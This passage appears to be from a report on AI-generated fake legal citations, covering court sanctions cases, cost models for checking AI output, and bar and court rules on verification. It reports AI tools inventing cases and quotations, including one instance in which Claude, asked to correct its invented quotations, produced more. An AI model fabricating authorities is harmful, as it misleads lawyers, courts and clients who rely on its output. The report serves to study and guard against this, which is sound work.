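A small manual check would probably have exposed the problem. If Feldman had looked up five of his 60 cases at random, he would have had about a 75% chance of finding at least one that did not exist, and looking up ten would have raised that chance to about 95%.

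Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, found the errors. Two days after Feldman filed the brief, MacMull sent him a list of its faulty citations and asked him to withdraw it. Feldman asked MacMull to check a new draft instead. MacMull refused and informed the court.

When Judge Failla ordered an explanation, Feldman's response included a quotation that he attributed to the *Mata* decision but that came from an article about *Mata*. He then submitted another brief with an invented citation, although he had cited the correct case properly in an earlier filing.

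Judge Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on the merits of its defence. Affable, the client, suffered most directly from its lawyer's failure to check. In October 2026, Failla also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work and costs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

### Dec v. Mullin and the size of penalties

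In March 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit publicly admonished a lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin* who had cited two cases that did not exist and quoted words that no court had written. It imposed no other penalty. The lawyer, who represented a Polish woman named Danuta Dec in her bid for an immigration waiver, denied using AI. She said that she had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she could not find.

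The judges thought the errors looked like AI hallucinations but found her denial plausible. There were few errors, and they mostly supported a point nobody disputed. She had also apologised and accepted responsibility. Bott (2026), in *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief*, notes that she was once the chief federal immigration judge, so she was familiar with legal citations.

If her account is right, an AI error reached the court through someone who had never used AI. A lawyer who copies a passage from an old brief cannot tell from the text whether a chatbot wrote part of it. A rule that requires lawyers to check only AI-assisted work would not have covered her.

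The Seventh Circuit was less lenient a few weeks later, when it sanctioned a lawyer in another immigration appeal, *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*. About half the cases in his brief either did not exist or were wrongly attributed to the Seventh Circuit, according to Municipal Minute's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026).

Two other appeals courts said explicitly that honesty could have reduced the penalty. They were the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), in an opinion by Chief Judge Elrod, and the Ninth Circuit in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026). Some of the details below come from Vaquill's summary of the two rulings.

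| Case | Faults in the first filing | What the lawyers did next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dec v. Mullin* | Two invented cases and a false quotation | Apologised and accepted responsibility | Public admonishment |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | Quotations, citations and claims that the cited cases did not support | Gave an explanation the court found less than forthcoming | $2,500 |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | At least six invented cases | Defended the cases and submitted fake copies | $5,000 |
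| *Lnu v. Blanche* | Multiple invented citations and quotations | Filed a correction that fell short of a full admission | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practice before the court |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | 14 invented cases | Submitted two more documents with false citations | Default judgment and $38,877.59 in fees and costs |

The size of a penalty is a poor measure of how badly lawyers checked the AI's output, because it also depends on what they did afterwards and on the court.

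### The reasons people gave

Lee, the barrister who tracks British cases, has also read hundreds from other countries, and concludes in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* that no single explanation covers them. Most of the reasons lawyers give concern either what they believed about the tool or what they expected a colleague to do.

#### Beliefs about the tool

Some lawyers still say, as Schwartz did, that they did not know a chatbot could invent sources. Law360's *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu* (2026) reports that a lawyer told a federal judge he was new to AI tools and had not understood the risk of hallucination. A lawyer in a Mississippi case gave similar testimony in January 2026, according to the Mississippi Free Press (2026), but the judge replied that under recent rulings, ignorance was no longer an excuse.

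The Illinois case *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* involved a more specific gap in knowledge. According to Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*, a law firm partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT for part of a brief, which cited a case that did not exist. She told the court she knew that AI could hallucinate but had not understood that it could generate fake case law.

There are reasons to doubt her explanation. She had published on the dangers of using AI without verification, and another court had sanctioned her for a filing with at least 12 invalid citations from ChatGPT. Pleading ignorance was also less damaging to her than admitting she knew the risk and took it.

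#### Asking the AI to correct itself

In *Brooks v. Lowe's*, a Louisiana lawyer used Anthropic's Claude to write a brief and gave the draft to a law clerk, who found invented quotations. The lawyer told Claude about the errors, asked it to correct them, and filed the new version without reading it. The judge called his decision to trust Claude a second time "difficult to fathom" in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026).

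The clerk's check had worked, but it covered only the first draft. A language model generates new wording when it revises a text and can introduce new errors, so someone has to check the revised version too. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

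#### Relying on a colleague

The Illinois partner also said she had not checked because other partners would review her work. They did, but the lead lawyer told the court he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. The firm's policy made whoever used AI responsible for meticulously reviewing its output. Each lawyer left the check to somebody else, so more reviewers would not have helped unless one of them had been specifically assigned to do it.

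The lead lawyer stressed that only one of the 58 cases cited was false. Opposing counsel then found 14 places where cited cases did not support the brief's claims. The court fined the firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000. The court was most critical of what the lawyers did after they'd had time to discover and disclose the full extent of the errors.

A spot check is also more likely to catch a problem when there are many errors. Looking up ten citations at random would very probably have exposed Feldman's brief, but it would have found a single invented case among 58 only 17% of the time.

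In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (Northern District of Mississippi, 2026), the judge fined four lawyers from both sides of the dispute a total of $8,000. One had admitted using AI for research, another using it for drafting, and the other two signing legal memoranda without checking the sources. According to The Straits Times, the judge warned against lawyers who act as a "rubberstamp" for colleagues.

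Courts can miss errors too. *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (Hoffee and Berman, 2026) describes a California dispute in which one side's lawyer cited invented cases in a letter to the other side. At the judge's direction, the other lawyer drafted an order that repeated the fake cases, and the judge approved it. The losing party appealed, but the appeals court held that he had given up the right to complain because his own lawyer had written the order.

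#### Time, and not noticing the AI

Several lawyers said they had been in a hurry. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that one blamed "tight time constraints" for phantom quotations in a motion he had drafted with Claude. Feldman gave the same reason for not visiting the library. Time pressure explains why people skip a check. It was presumably also part of why they used AI, but they did not use the time they saved on drafting to check the results.

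People may also not realise they are using AI. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case, apparently from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the Guardian passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution. Lawyers who have learned to distrust chatbots may be less cautious with search engines.

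### Judges and consultants

Judges can let AI errors through too. In October 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley released letters in which two federal judges explained mistakes in rulings they had withdrawn that summer. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

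Both judges' offices had a checking procedure, but staff issued the rulings before anyone had completed it. Neither judge claimed to have read the errors and believed them. Better knowledge of AI would not have prevented the early release, but a system that blocked publication until someone had signed off the citations might have. In both cases, lawyers involved in the dispute noticed that something was wrong.

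Consultancy reports, unlike court filings, have no opposing side to look for mistakes. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report to the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited nonexistent works, including a book attributed to a professor at his university. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

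The department published a corrected version in October 2025, with a disclosure that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, and the department said that the recommendations had not changed. That may be because they rested on other evidence. If so, the false references did little except make the report look well researched, and a client interested mainly in the recommendations would have had little reason to check the references. Rudge caught the false ones because he knew the field well enough to be suspicious of an unfamiliar title.

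### Missing filings and uneven detection

These cases do not show how often AI-assisted work contains errors, because nobody counts the filings that were sound. The 587 entries involving American lawyers would be about 0.6% of their AI-assisted filings since 2023 if they had filed 100,000 such documents, and about 0.006% if they had filed ten million. Most lawyers may have become more careful while the number using AI grew, so Willison's early hope could have been partly right.

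Entries in Charlotin's database involving American lawyers grew about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025, but this could have happened without lawyers becoming more careless. Lawyers were probably using AI more, opponents and judges had learned to look for invented cases, and the database had become well known enough for people to send Charlotin examples.

Whether anyone detects an error depends heavily on who reads the document. MacMull found the fake citations in *Flycatcher* within two days, while the government's lawyers missed both in *Dec*. In *Withers*, each side had its own unchecked AI errors. ABA Journal's *2 government attorneys resign over use of fake AI citations* (2026) reports that a federal judge discovered nine invented citations in a motion by lawyers for the city of New Orleans, two of whom later resigned. The fee award to MacMull gives lawyers a financial reason to check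 their opponents' citations, so the number of known cases could rise even if errors become less common.

Some errors are discovered but never recorded in a database. In a New York bankruptcy case, opposing lawyers privately pointed out invented citations, and the party that had submitted them then told the court, according to National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026). If the party had withdrawn the filing before the judge read it, there might have been no ruling to record.

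A Social Science Space analysis of cases up to December 2025 found that invented citations were the most common type of AI error, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. They are also the easiest to prove, because a search of a legal database usually shows whether a case exists. Someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports an argument. If an AI tool leaves out the most relevant case, checking the filing for false statements won't reveal the omission.

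## Models of when checking an AI output is worth its cost

Many of the lawyers who filed invented cases said they had been too busy to check them. Checking takes time, and even a careful person won't check everything an AI tool produces equally thoroughly. Users have to decide how much to check by weighing the time and effort a check takes against the harm it would probably prevent. Several formal models from 2026 build on this comparison, and one legal scholar argues that in legal work, checking will often use up the time AI saves.

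### The checking rule

Suppose an AI output has a probability *p* of containing an error, and the error would cost *L* if nobody caught it. Someone who uses the output unchecked loses *pL* on average. A check costs *c* and catches the error with probability *d*. Someone who checks pays *c* and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average from errors the check misses. Checking is therefore the cheaper option when

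*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If correcting an error also has a cost, *L* is the loss avoided minus that cost. The rule leaves out false alarms, where a check leads someone to reject a correct answer.

An easy check is worth little if *d* is close to zero. The Louisiana lawyer asked Claude to correct the quotations it had invented, which took almost no effort, but Claude missed the errors or added new ones.

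Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that lawyers lack adequate evidence on how often AI tools fail at legal work (*p*), how serious the failures are (*L*) and how easy they are to detect (*d*). The numbers in the following examples are therefore illustrations, not estimates.

### A brief with 60 citations and a low-stakes email

A lawyer uses AI to draft a brief in which each citation has a 2% chance of being invented. Looking up a citation in a legal database catches 95% of invented cases and takes three minutes, which costs $15 at $300 an hour. An invented case that reaches the court costs the lawyer $10,000 in penalties and lost business. Each look-up therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.95 × $10,000 = $190, far more than the $15 it costs. It would still be worth doing if only one citation in 600 were invented.

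Multiplying $190 by 60 would overstate the benefit, because one invented case may cause most of the harm. Suppose the lawyer loses $10,000 once, however many invented cases the brief contains. Without checking, there is a 70% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98⁶⁰), for an average loss of about $7,000. Looking up all 60 costs $900 and reduces that chance to about 6%, or an average loss of about $600, for a total of about $1,500.

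The 2% is within the range measured in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), which gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive versions of ChatGPT. The best version, from 2024, invented or mismatched 1.23% of its citations, compared with 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, which leaves more to check.

Court penalties raise *L*. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) claims that lawyers now check AI-drafted briefs because failing to check costs more than checking. The example supports the arithmetic, but many lawyers still don't check, since Charlotin's database for 2026 includes hundreds of American lawyers. They may underestimate *p*, expect nobody to notice, or leave out the client's losses, which in *Flycatcher* included the whole case.

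A careful check may not be worth its cost for an email proposing a meeting with a colleague. Suppose the email has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that would take $5 worth of time to sort out. A careful one-minute reading costs $1 at $60 an hour and catches 90% of mistakes, so it saves only about 23 cents on average. A ten-second glance at the date and time costs 17 cents. If it catches 80% of mistakes, it saves 20 cents and is barely worth doing. If the email instead quoted a price to a customer and a mistake would cost $500, the careful reading would save $22.50.

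### Errors that are rarer but harder to spot

Now suppose the lawyer switches to a tool that never invents cases but misdescribes 0.5% of the real ones it cites. Checking that a case exists no longer helps. She has to read each case, which takes 20 minutes and catches 80% of the errors. The loss is still $10,000 if at least one error reaches the court.

| | Invented cases | Real cases misdescribed |
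|---|---|---|
| Chance that a citation is wrong | 2% | 0.5% |
| Cost of checking one citation | $15 | $100 |
| Share of errors the check catches | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of an error in the brief, unchecked | 70% | 26% |
| Chance of an error in the brief, all checked | 6% | 6% |
| Average total cost, unchecked | $7,000 | $2,600 |
| Average total cost, all checked | $1,500 | $6,600 |

The second tool makes a quarter as many errors as the first, but the lawyer ends up $1,100 worse off with it. She saves money by checking everything from the first tool and nothing from the second, so the brief she files with the second is over four times as likely to contain an error. With the second tool, reading a case would save her money only if an error in that citation would cost more than $25,000, which might be true of the few cases her argument depends on.

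The rule identifies which checks are worth the effort, but professional duties can require others. Judge Failla wrote that citing cases one has not read breaks the rules, whatever the chance of an error.

### Good averages that hide local failures

A tool's average error rate may be the wrong value to use for *p* in the rule. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an AI tool to a bridge. The pylons are tasks for which the tool has the correct answer. Between them, it estimates from the nearest pylon on each side, and it is least reliable in the middle of a long span.

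In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the right answer changes randomly from one task to the next. For a task at distances *u* and *v* from the nearest pylons, the expected squared error is *uv*/(*u* + *v*). This is zero at a pylon and averages one-sixth of the length of the span between two pylons. Not using the tool is worth 0, and using it is worth 1 − error/*q*, where *q* is small when mistakes are serious or hard to verify.

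In Gans's example, a bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance a person walks is on the 8-metre spans. Averaged over her walk, the span she is on is 6.8 metres long (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8).

Suppose *q* is 1. Someone who goes by the average span would expect the tool to be worth 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17 per task. But a user whose tasks fall evenly along the bridge would get 1 − 6.8/6, or about −0.13 per task, so she would do better not to use it. If she could see which span she was on and used the tool only on the short ones, she would gain 0.67 on a fifth of her tasks, an average of 0.13 across all her tasks, with no improvement in the tool itself.

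If added pylons shortened the spans to 1 and 4 metres, the tool would be worth using everywhere at this value of *q*. The user would still spend 80% of her time on the 4-metre spans, where most of the error would remain. This could explain how a model's failures can continue to surprise people even as it improves on benchmarks.

The gap between 5 and 6.8 metres depends on how the average is measured. A benchmark that sampled questions at random from a user's own work would include long spans in proportion and give the right average. People may also choose tasks they expect the tool to do well, and so meet fewer long spans than in the model. Neither objection affects the value of knowing which span one is on.

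To test the model, researchers could compare a tool's benchmark errors with its errors on a random sample of users' real tasks. They could then give some randomly chosen users a guide to the tool's reliability on each kind of task. If Gans is right, the guide should help most when the tool is not yet good enough to use without one.

### A worker who overrates the tool

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, give it to AI unchecked, or give it to AI and check the result. If she finds an error, she does the task again herself. Let *a* be the AI's success rate, *w* her own success rate, *V* the difference in value to her between success and failure, and *R* her cost of doing the task. Checking then brings her a net gain of

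(1 − *a*) × *d* × (*wV* − *R*) − *c*

This is the same checking rule, where the loss avoided is the value of redoing the task. She chooses how much effort to put into checking, and more effort raises both *d* and *c*.

The table uses the researchers' default values to show the case of a worker who believes that the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true rate is 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure costs her 6, so *V* is 14. For her employer, the figures are 14 and 12, and the employer also bears 30% of her effort costs. Doing the task herself costs her 1, and she is so poor at finding AI errors that checking isn't worthwhile.

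| | Does the task herself | Uses AI, as she expects | Uses AI, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Value to the worker | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Value to the employer | 7.2 | 6.2 | 4.9 |

She gives the task to the AI because she expects 3.8 instead of 3.5, but she gets 3.1. Her decision changes at a believed success rate of about 68%, so an error of five percentage points is enough to change it. Overrating the AI also makes a check look less valuable, because she expects fewer errors.

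Correcting her belief would solve the problem in this case, but not if doing the task herself cost her 2. She would then get 2.5 from doing it and 3.1 from using the AI, so she would use the AI even if she knew the true rate. Her employer would get 4.9 instead of 6.9. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation. It comes from a difference in incentives, so to prevent it an employer would have to reward checking or make it easier.

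The model assumes that workers weigh costs and benefits exactly, and that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Experiments on reliance give reason to doubt both assumptions. Huang and colleagues use records of clinicians reading chest X-rays to show how to fit the model to data, but they present this as an illustration, not a test. One clinician got 44.7% of 38 cases completely right alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI alone got 36.8%. They infer from these figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. This estimate is very uncertain, because the clinician's score with AI and the AI's score alone differ by a single case.

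A proper test would measure how often each worker succeeds alone, how often the AI succeeds alone, and what share of the AI's errors the worker catches. Researchers could then tell randomly chosen workers different success rates and see whether they switch as abruptly as the model predicts.

### When a more capable AI leaves the pair worse off

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), the worker's problem is how to divide limited time between projects. She spends a fixed time *t*₀ setting up each project, the AI attempts it, and she reviews the result for a time *t*. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*αs*), where *s* is its scale and *α* measures how well scale translates into success on this kind of work. Review corrects a failure with probability 1 − e^(−*t*). With *C* hours available, the expected number of successful projects is

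(1 − e^(−*αs* − *t*)) × *C*/(*t* + *t*₀)

More review raises the first factor but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows *s*, for instance from the model's version, but may misjudge *α*.

Suppose set-up takes three hours, the worker has 100 hours, and she thinks *α* is twice its true value. She chooses the amount of review that would be best if her belief were right.

| | Older AI | Newer AI |
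|---|---|---|
| AI's real success rate | 40% | 50% |
| Success rate the worker believes | 64% | 75% |
| Review per project | 29 minutes | None |
| Projects attempted | 28.8 | 33.3 |
| Successful projects | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| Successful projects if she knew the real rate | 19.5 | 20.4 |

The newer AI is better, but the worker stops reviewing its output and completes fewer successful projects. If she knew its real success rate, she would review each project for about 54 minutes and benefit from the improvement. The harm would end once the real success rate passed about 54%, because she would then do better than with the older AI even without reviewing.

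This happens only when the misjudgement is large. If she overestimated the AI by less, believing 75% when the truth was 66%, better AI would raise her output throughout. If she underrated the AI, output would also rise with its capability, but more slowly. Qi and Wang expect misjudgements to last, because models change quickly and people often learn whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice.

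In the model, a worker whose project fails earns nothing but faces no further penalty, which understates the harm of failure in law or medicine. The software company that He and colleagues studied fits part of the pattern. Its output rose and visible review fell, but its records showed no sudden drop in quality. Researchers could test the pattern directly by giving workers an older and a newer AI model for comparable tasks, asking them to estimate each model's success rate, and recording review time and final errors. Telling some workers the real rates would show whether misjudgement causes any decline in quality.

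### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more lawyers need to verify its output, so AI's net value is often negligible. He defines net value as the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification, according to a passage quoted in Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*. His reasons are that AI models have no built-in connection to the facts, that lawyers cannot see how the models reach an answer, and that lawyers have strict duties of honesty and accuracy. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), a commentary for general readers, he calls the argument a hypothesis.

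Above the Law gives the example of legal research that would take ten hours without AI, and for which AI returns 25 citations. Confirming that each case exists and supports the claim could take eight hours or more. At 20 minutes a case, checking would take 8 hours 20 minutes, so using AI would save less than two hours. Confirming only that the cases exist would take 75 minutes at three minutes each, so most of the checking time is spent reading them.

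Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique from a legal practitioner's standpoint, objects that lawyers already verify the work of juniors and experts, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. If a lawyer would have read all 25 cases anyway, reading them is not extra work caused by AI. But then the AI saved her only the time it would have taken to find them, and the net saving is the same. The critique also criticizes Yuvaraj for offering no time measurements, though it reports none itself. A reader replied that AI adds a new burden, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist.

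The paradox is most convincing where checking an output means redoing the work. Williams notes that this is the only way to find an omission. Only someone who has read a 500-page record can be sure that a summary of it omits nothing important.

Other tasks are much quicker to check than to do. If a lawyer needs one case with unusual facts, finding it might take five hours and reading it 20 minutes. Even if only the AI's fourth suggestion was suitable, reading all four would take her 80 minutes. This works because she can recognise a suitable case when she reads it and doesn't need to know that it is the best one. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) also notes that checking takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work.

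Yuvaraj's argument therefore fits some legal tasks well, but it doesn't establish that verification effort must rise in step with efficiency. Researchers could test how often it does by randomly assigning legal tasks to lawyers with and without AI, then recording total time and remaining errors. METR measured total time this way in a trial with software developers and found that early-2025 tools slowed them down. It is therefore possible to lose all the time AI saves, but the trial doesn't establish what would happen with current tools or in legal work.

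### Sampling and automatic citation checks

A lawyer could try to reduce the cost by checking only a sample. Suppose she looks up ten of the 60 citations in the first example, for $150. If each has an independent 2% chance of being invented, she has about a 17% chance of finding a problem. A clean sample is a poor reason to stop, because even if all ten are sound, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the other 50 is invented. Finding an invented case is a good reason to check everything, since some briefs, like Feldman's, contain many.

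Williams goes further and argues that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document, because it is a single piece of writing and not a sample from a larger set. That seems too strong for citations, which form a finite list that a lawyer can sample. But the argument is right about omissions, since nobody has a list of the missing cases to sample from.

Automatic checks can cover every citation, but they miss errors and raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested AI systems on excerpts from legal documents, most of them real briefs into which the researchers had inserted errors. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained errors. Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained errors. GPT-5 found 83.2% of misrepresented cases but only 52.8%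 of wrong page references. Some false alarms arose because the free database the systems searched lacked 132 of the genuine citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two-thirds of those as false.

A larger share of flags would be false alarms in an ordinary brief, because about a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained errors, compared with 2% in the example. If the systems flagged sound citations at the same rate as in the test, and each flag concerned one citation, GPT-5 would flag about 24 sound citations out of 60 and Claude Code about four.

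Suppose the lawyer uses Claude Code and looks up only the citations it flags. For invented cases, this saves her over $800 in look-ups but leaves a 38% chance that one reaches the court. Her average total cost is about $3,900, compared with $1,500 if she looks up all 60 citations, so the automatic check is a poor substitute for looking up every citation.

For misdescribed cases, where reading everything was too expensive, the same approach lowers the total from $2,600 to about $1,800. She reads about four cases, and the chance of an error in the brief falls from 26% to 14%. This calculation assumes that Claude Code is as good at finding misdescribed cases as at finding errors overall, and it leaves out the cost of running Claude Code. The researchers also warn that results on short excerpts with inserted errors may not carry over to real filings, which can contain hundreds of citations.

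## What professional bodies tell their members about checking AI outputs

People can reasonably leave some AI outputs unchecked when the effort of checking outweighs the harm it would prevent, but professional bodies and courts limit that freedom. Nearly all hold professionals responsible for work done with AI, but they differ on what professionals must check, what they must check it against, and whether they can do less when the risk is low. Lawyers have some of the most detailed rules, largely because invented cases keep turning up in court filings.

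### Checking according to the tool and the task

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules of conduct most US states have adapted, says how much checking a lawyer should do depends on the tool and the task. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. She need not read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. The ABA also says a tool built for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good results with it before.

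Testing the tool first is sound because it compares the summaries with the contracts themselves. But a small test can miss a serious problem. If one summary in ten contained an error, a test on 20 contracts would find no errors about 12% of the time. A good result also applies only to similar contracts and to the tested version of the tool. Past experience is a weaker reason to check less, since a lawyer who never noticed a tool's errors will remember it as reliable.

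The ABA is stricter about papers filed in court. Before submitting them, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to mention a precedent the court has to follow. To catch such an omission, a lawyer has to know the law already or research it herself.

### Reading every cited case

The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, requires lawyers to check every citation, however low the risk of error seems. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) wrote that no court filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", a standard he took from a 2025 California decision, *Noland v. Land of the Free*. A single fake case can be enough for a penalty, even if other cases in the brief are real and support the same point.

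The standard applies wherever a citation came from. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in the *Whiting* briefs, but LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that they did not expressly find that AI had produced them. The standard would therefore cover the lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin*, who denied using AI.

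Three weeks later, the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) showed why a lawyer has to read cases as well as look them up. Steven Howe, a lawyer with 40 years' experience, was representing a man appealing his sentence. One of his staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal research company Westlaw, to create a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours.

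Every authority the judges flagged was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources Howe gave for them, and the brief misdescribed two earlier rulings. For instance, the court had upheld an increase in a defendant's sentencing level, but the brief described the increase as reversed. Searching for the case names would not have revealed these errors. Howe spent six hours adding to the draft, but he admitted that he had not adequately reviewed it. He still needed to compare it with its sources.

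The judges also ruled that Howe or another lawyer should have supervised the AI's work, which he had left to staff. They added that lawyers need to understand how even tools from trusted legal technology companies can go wrong, and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in such products. The ABA's view that legal tools may need less checking is compatible with this ruling, because the ABA also requires lawyers to review every citation in court papers. But a lawyer who remembered only the ABA's more lenient passage could easily make Howe's mistake.

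The strict standard covers citations, so it would not lead a lawyer to a relevant case that the AI had left out. It also does not cover the facts of the dispute. One of the *Whiting* briefs claimed that a lower court had imposed penalties without warning, but the other side had filed a motion asking for them. Reading every cited case would not have exposed that error, though lawyers have a separate duty not to misrepresent the record.

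Errors that a lawyer misses can also harm other people. In *Farris*, the court spent time investigating the briefs and had to appoint a new lawyer, which delayed the client's appeal. Reading everything can burden a lawyer more than the errors it prevents would have, so a lawyer who considered only the consequences for herself would check too little. This is a good argument for a fixed rule.

### California's successive drafts

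The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, has tried both approaches. In August 2025, the state's Supreme Court directed the Bar to consider turning its AI guidance into formal rules and to address AI agents. A first draft in March 2026 would have required lawyers to review and verify AI outputs, and LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) described it the same way.

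The bar's ethics committee changed the draft after public comment. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would require lawyers to exercise professional judgement about every aspect of their AI use, including what they put into a tool and what they get out of it. The duty to verify would apply specifically to legal authorities they cite to a court, a client or another party. When citing to a court, they would have to make sure that no authority is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. Comments on this version closed on 6 August 2026.

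The narrower duty is easier to justify in terms of the work it requires, because a rule to verify every output would cover a list of ideas for a meeting as well as a brief. But the new draft leaves the checking of some important outputs to the lawyer's judgement. For example, a summary of a client's documents can omit a crucial fact without citing any law.

Meanwhile, the state legislature passed its own law. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), contains two duties to verify. Lawyers who use generative AI must take "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of its outputs and correct any errors in material they use. Separately, every citation in a court filing must be "personally verified" by a lawyer responsible for the filing, whether or not the citation came from AI. The governor signed the act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

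An earlier version of the citation rule used the Sixth Circuit's words, "personally read and verified". Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* reports that legislators amended that sentence late in the process, and the final text omits "read". A lawyer could therefore argue that confirming a case exists is enough.

Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) suggests that California's "reasonable steps" duty may require lawyers to confirm that a case exists, is still good law and supports the point they cite it for. It is hard to confirm that a case supports a point without reading at least part of it. On Mondaq's interpretation, the responsible lawyer also cannot rely solely on someone else's check. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, has already told lawyers to read everything they cite, according to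 WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026).

The citation rule also gives law firms a reason to decide who checks citations, because it is part of a statute that normally makes a firm jointly responsible for violations by its partners and employees, according to Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026). In the Chicago Housing Authority case, the partner who used ChatGPT expected her colleagues to check the citations, but the lead lawyer did not think that was part of his review.

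The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives lawyers a greater duty of oversight as AI agents become more autonomous. A lawyer must understand when an agent can act without a prompt and what data it can access. She must not let it file documents or communicate with a court on her behalf, and she must review and approve every document before it goes to court. She must also periodically reassess the agent, because updates can change how it behaves.

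A final review may not be enough to supervise an agent. If an agent chose which documents to read and which arguments to pursue, the finished brief may not show what the agent ignored. The bar recognises part of this problem and warns that an agent's choices can shape strategic decisions that belong to the lawyer. It also insists that competence means more than catching invented cases.

### The English courts

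In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited fictitious authorities. The judges wrote that freely available tools such as ChatGPT cannot do reliable legal research, and that lawyers who use AI for research anyway have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. Their examples of such sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments, and the databases of reputable legal publishers.

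When professional bodies name the sources for checking AI outputs, they rule out relying on an AI tool to confirm or correct its own work, as American lawyers did in *Mata v. Avianca* and *Brooks v. Lowe's*. Neither a second answer from the same tool nor an answer from another chatbot is an authoritative source.

The duty in *Ayinde* is also broader than the Sixth Circuit's standard, because it covers research used to advise a client as well as research used in court. It extends to lawyers who rely on AI research done by someone else, as Edge (2025) notes in a summary of the ruling. The judges say that heads of chambers (groups of barristers who share offices) and law firm partners must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands these duties. The New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that courts will ask in future cases whether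 they have done so.

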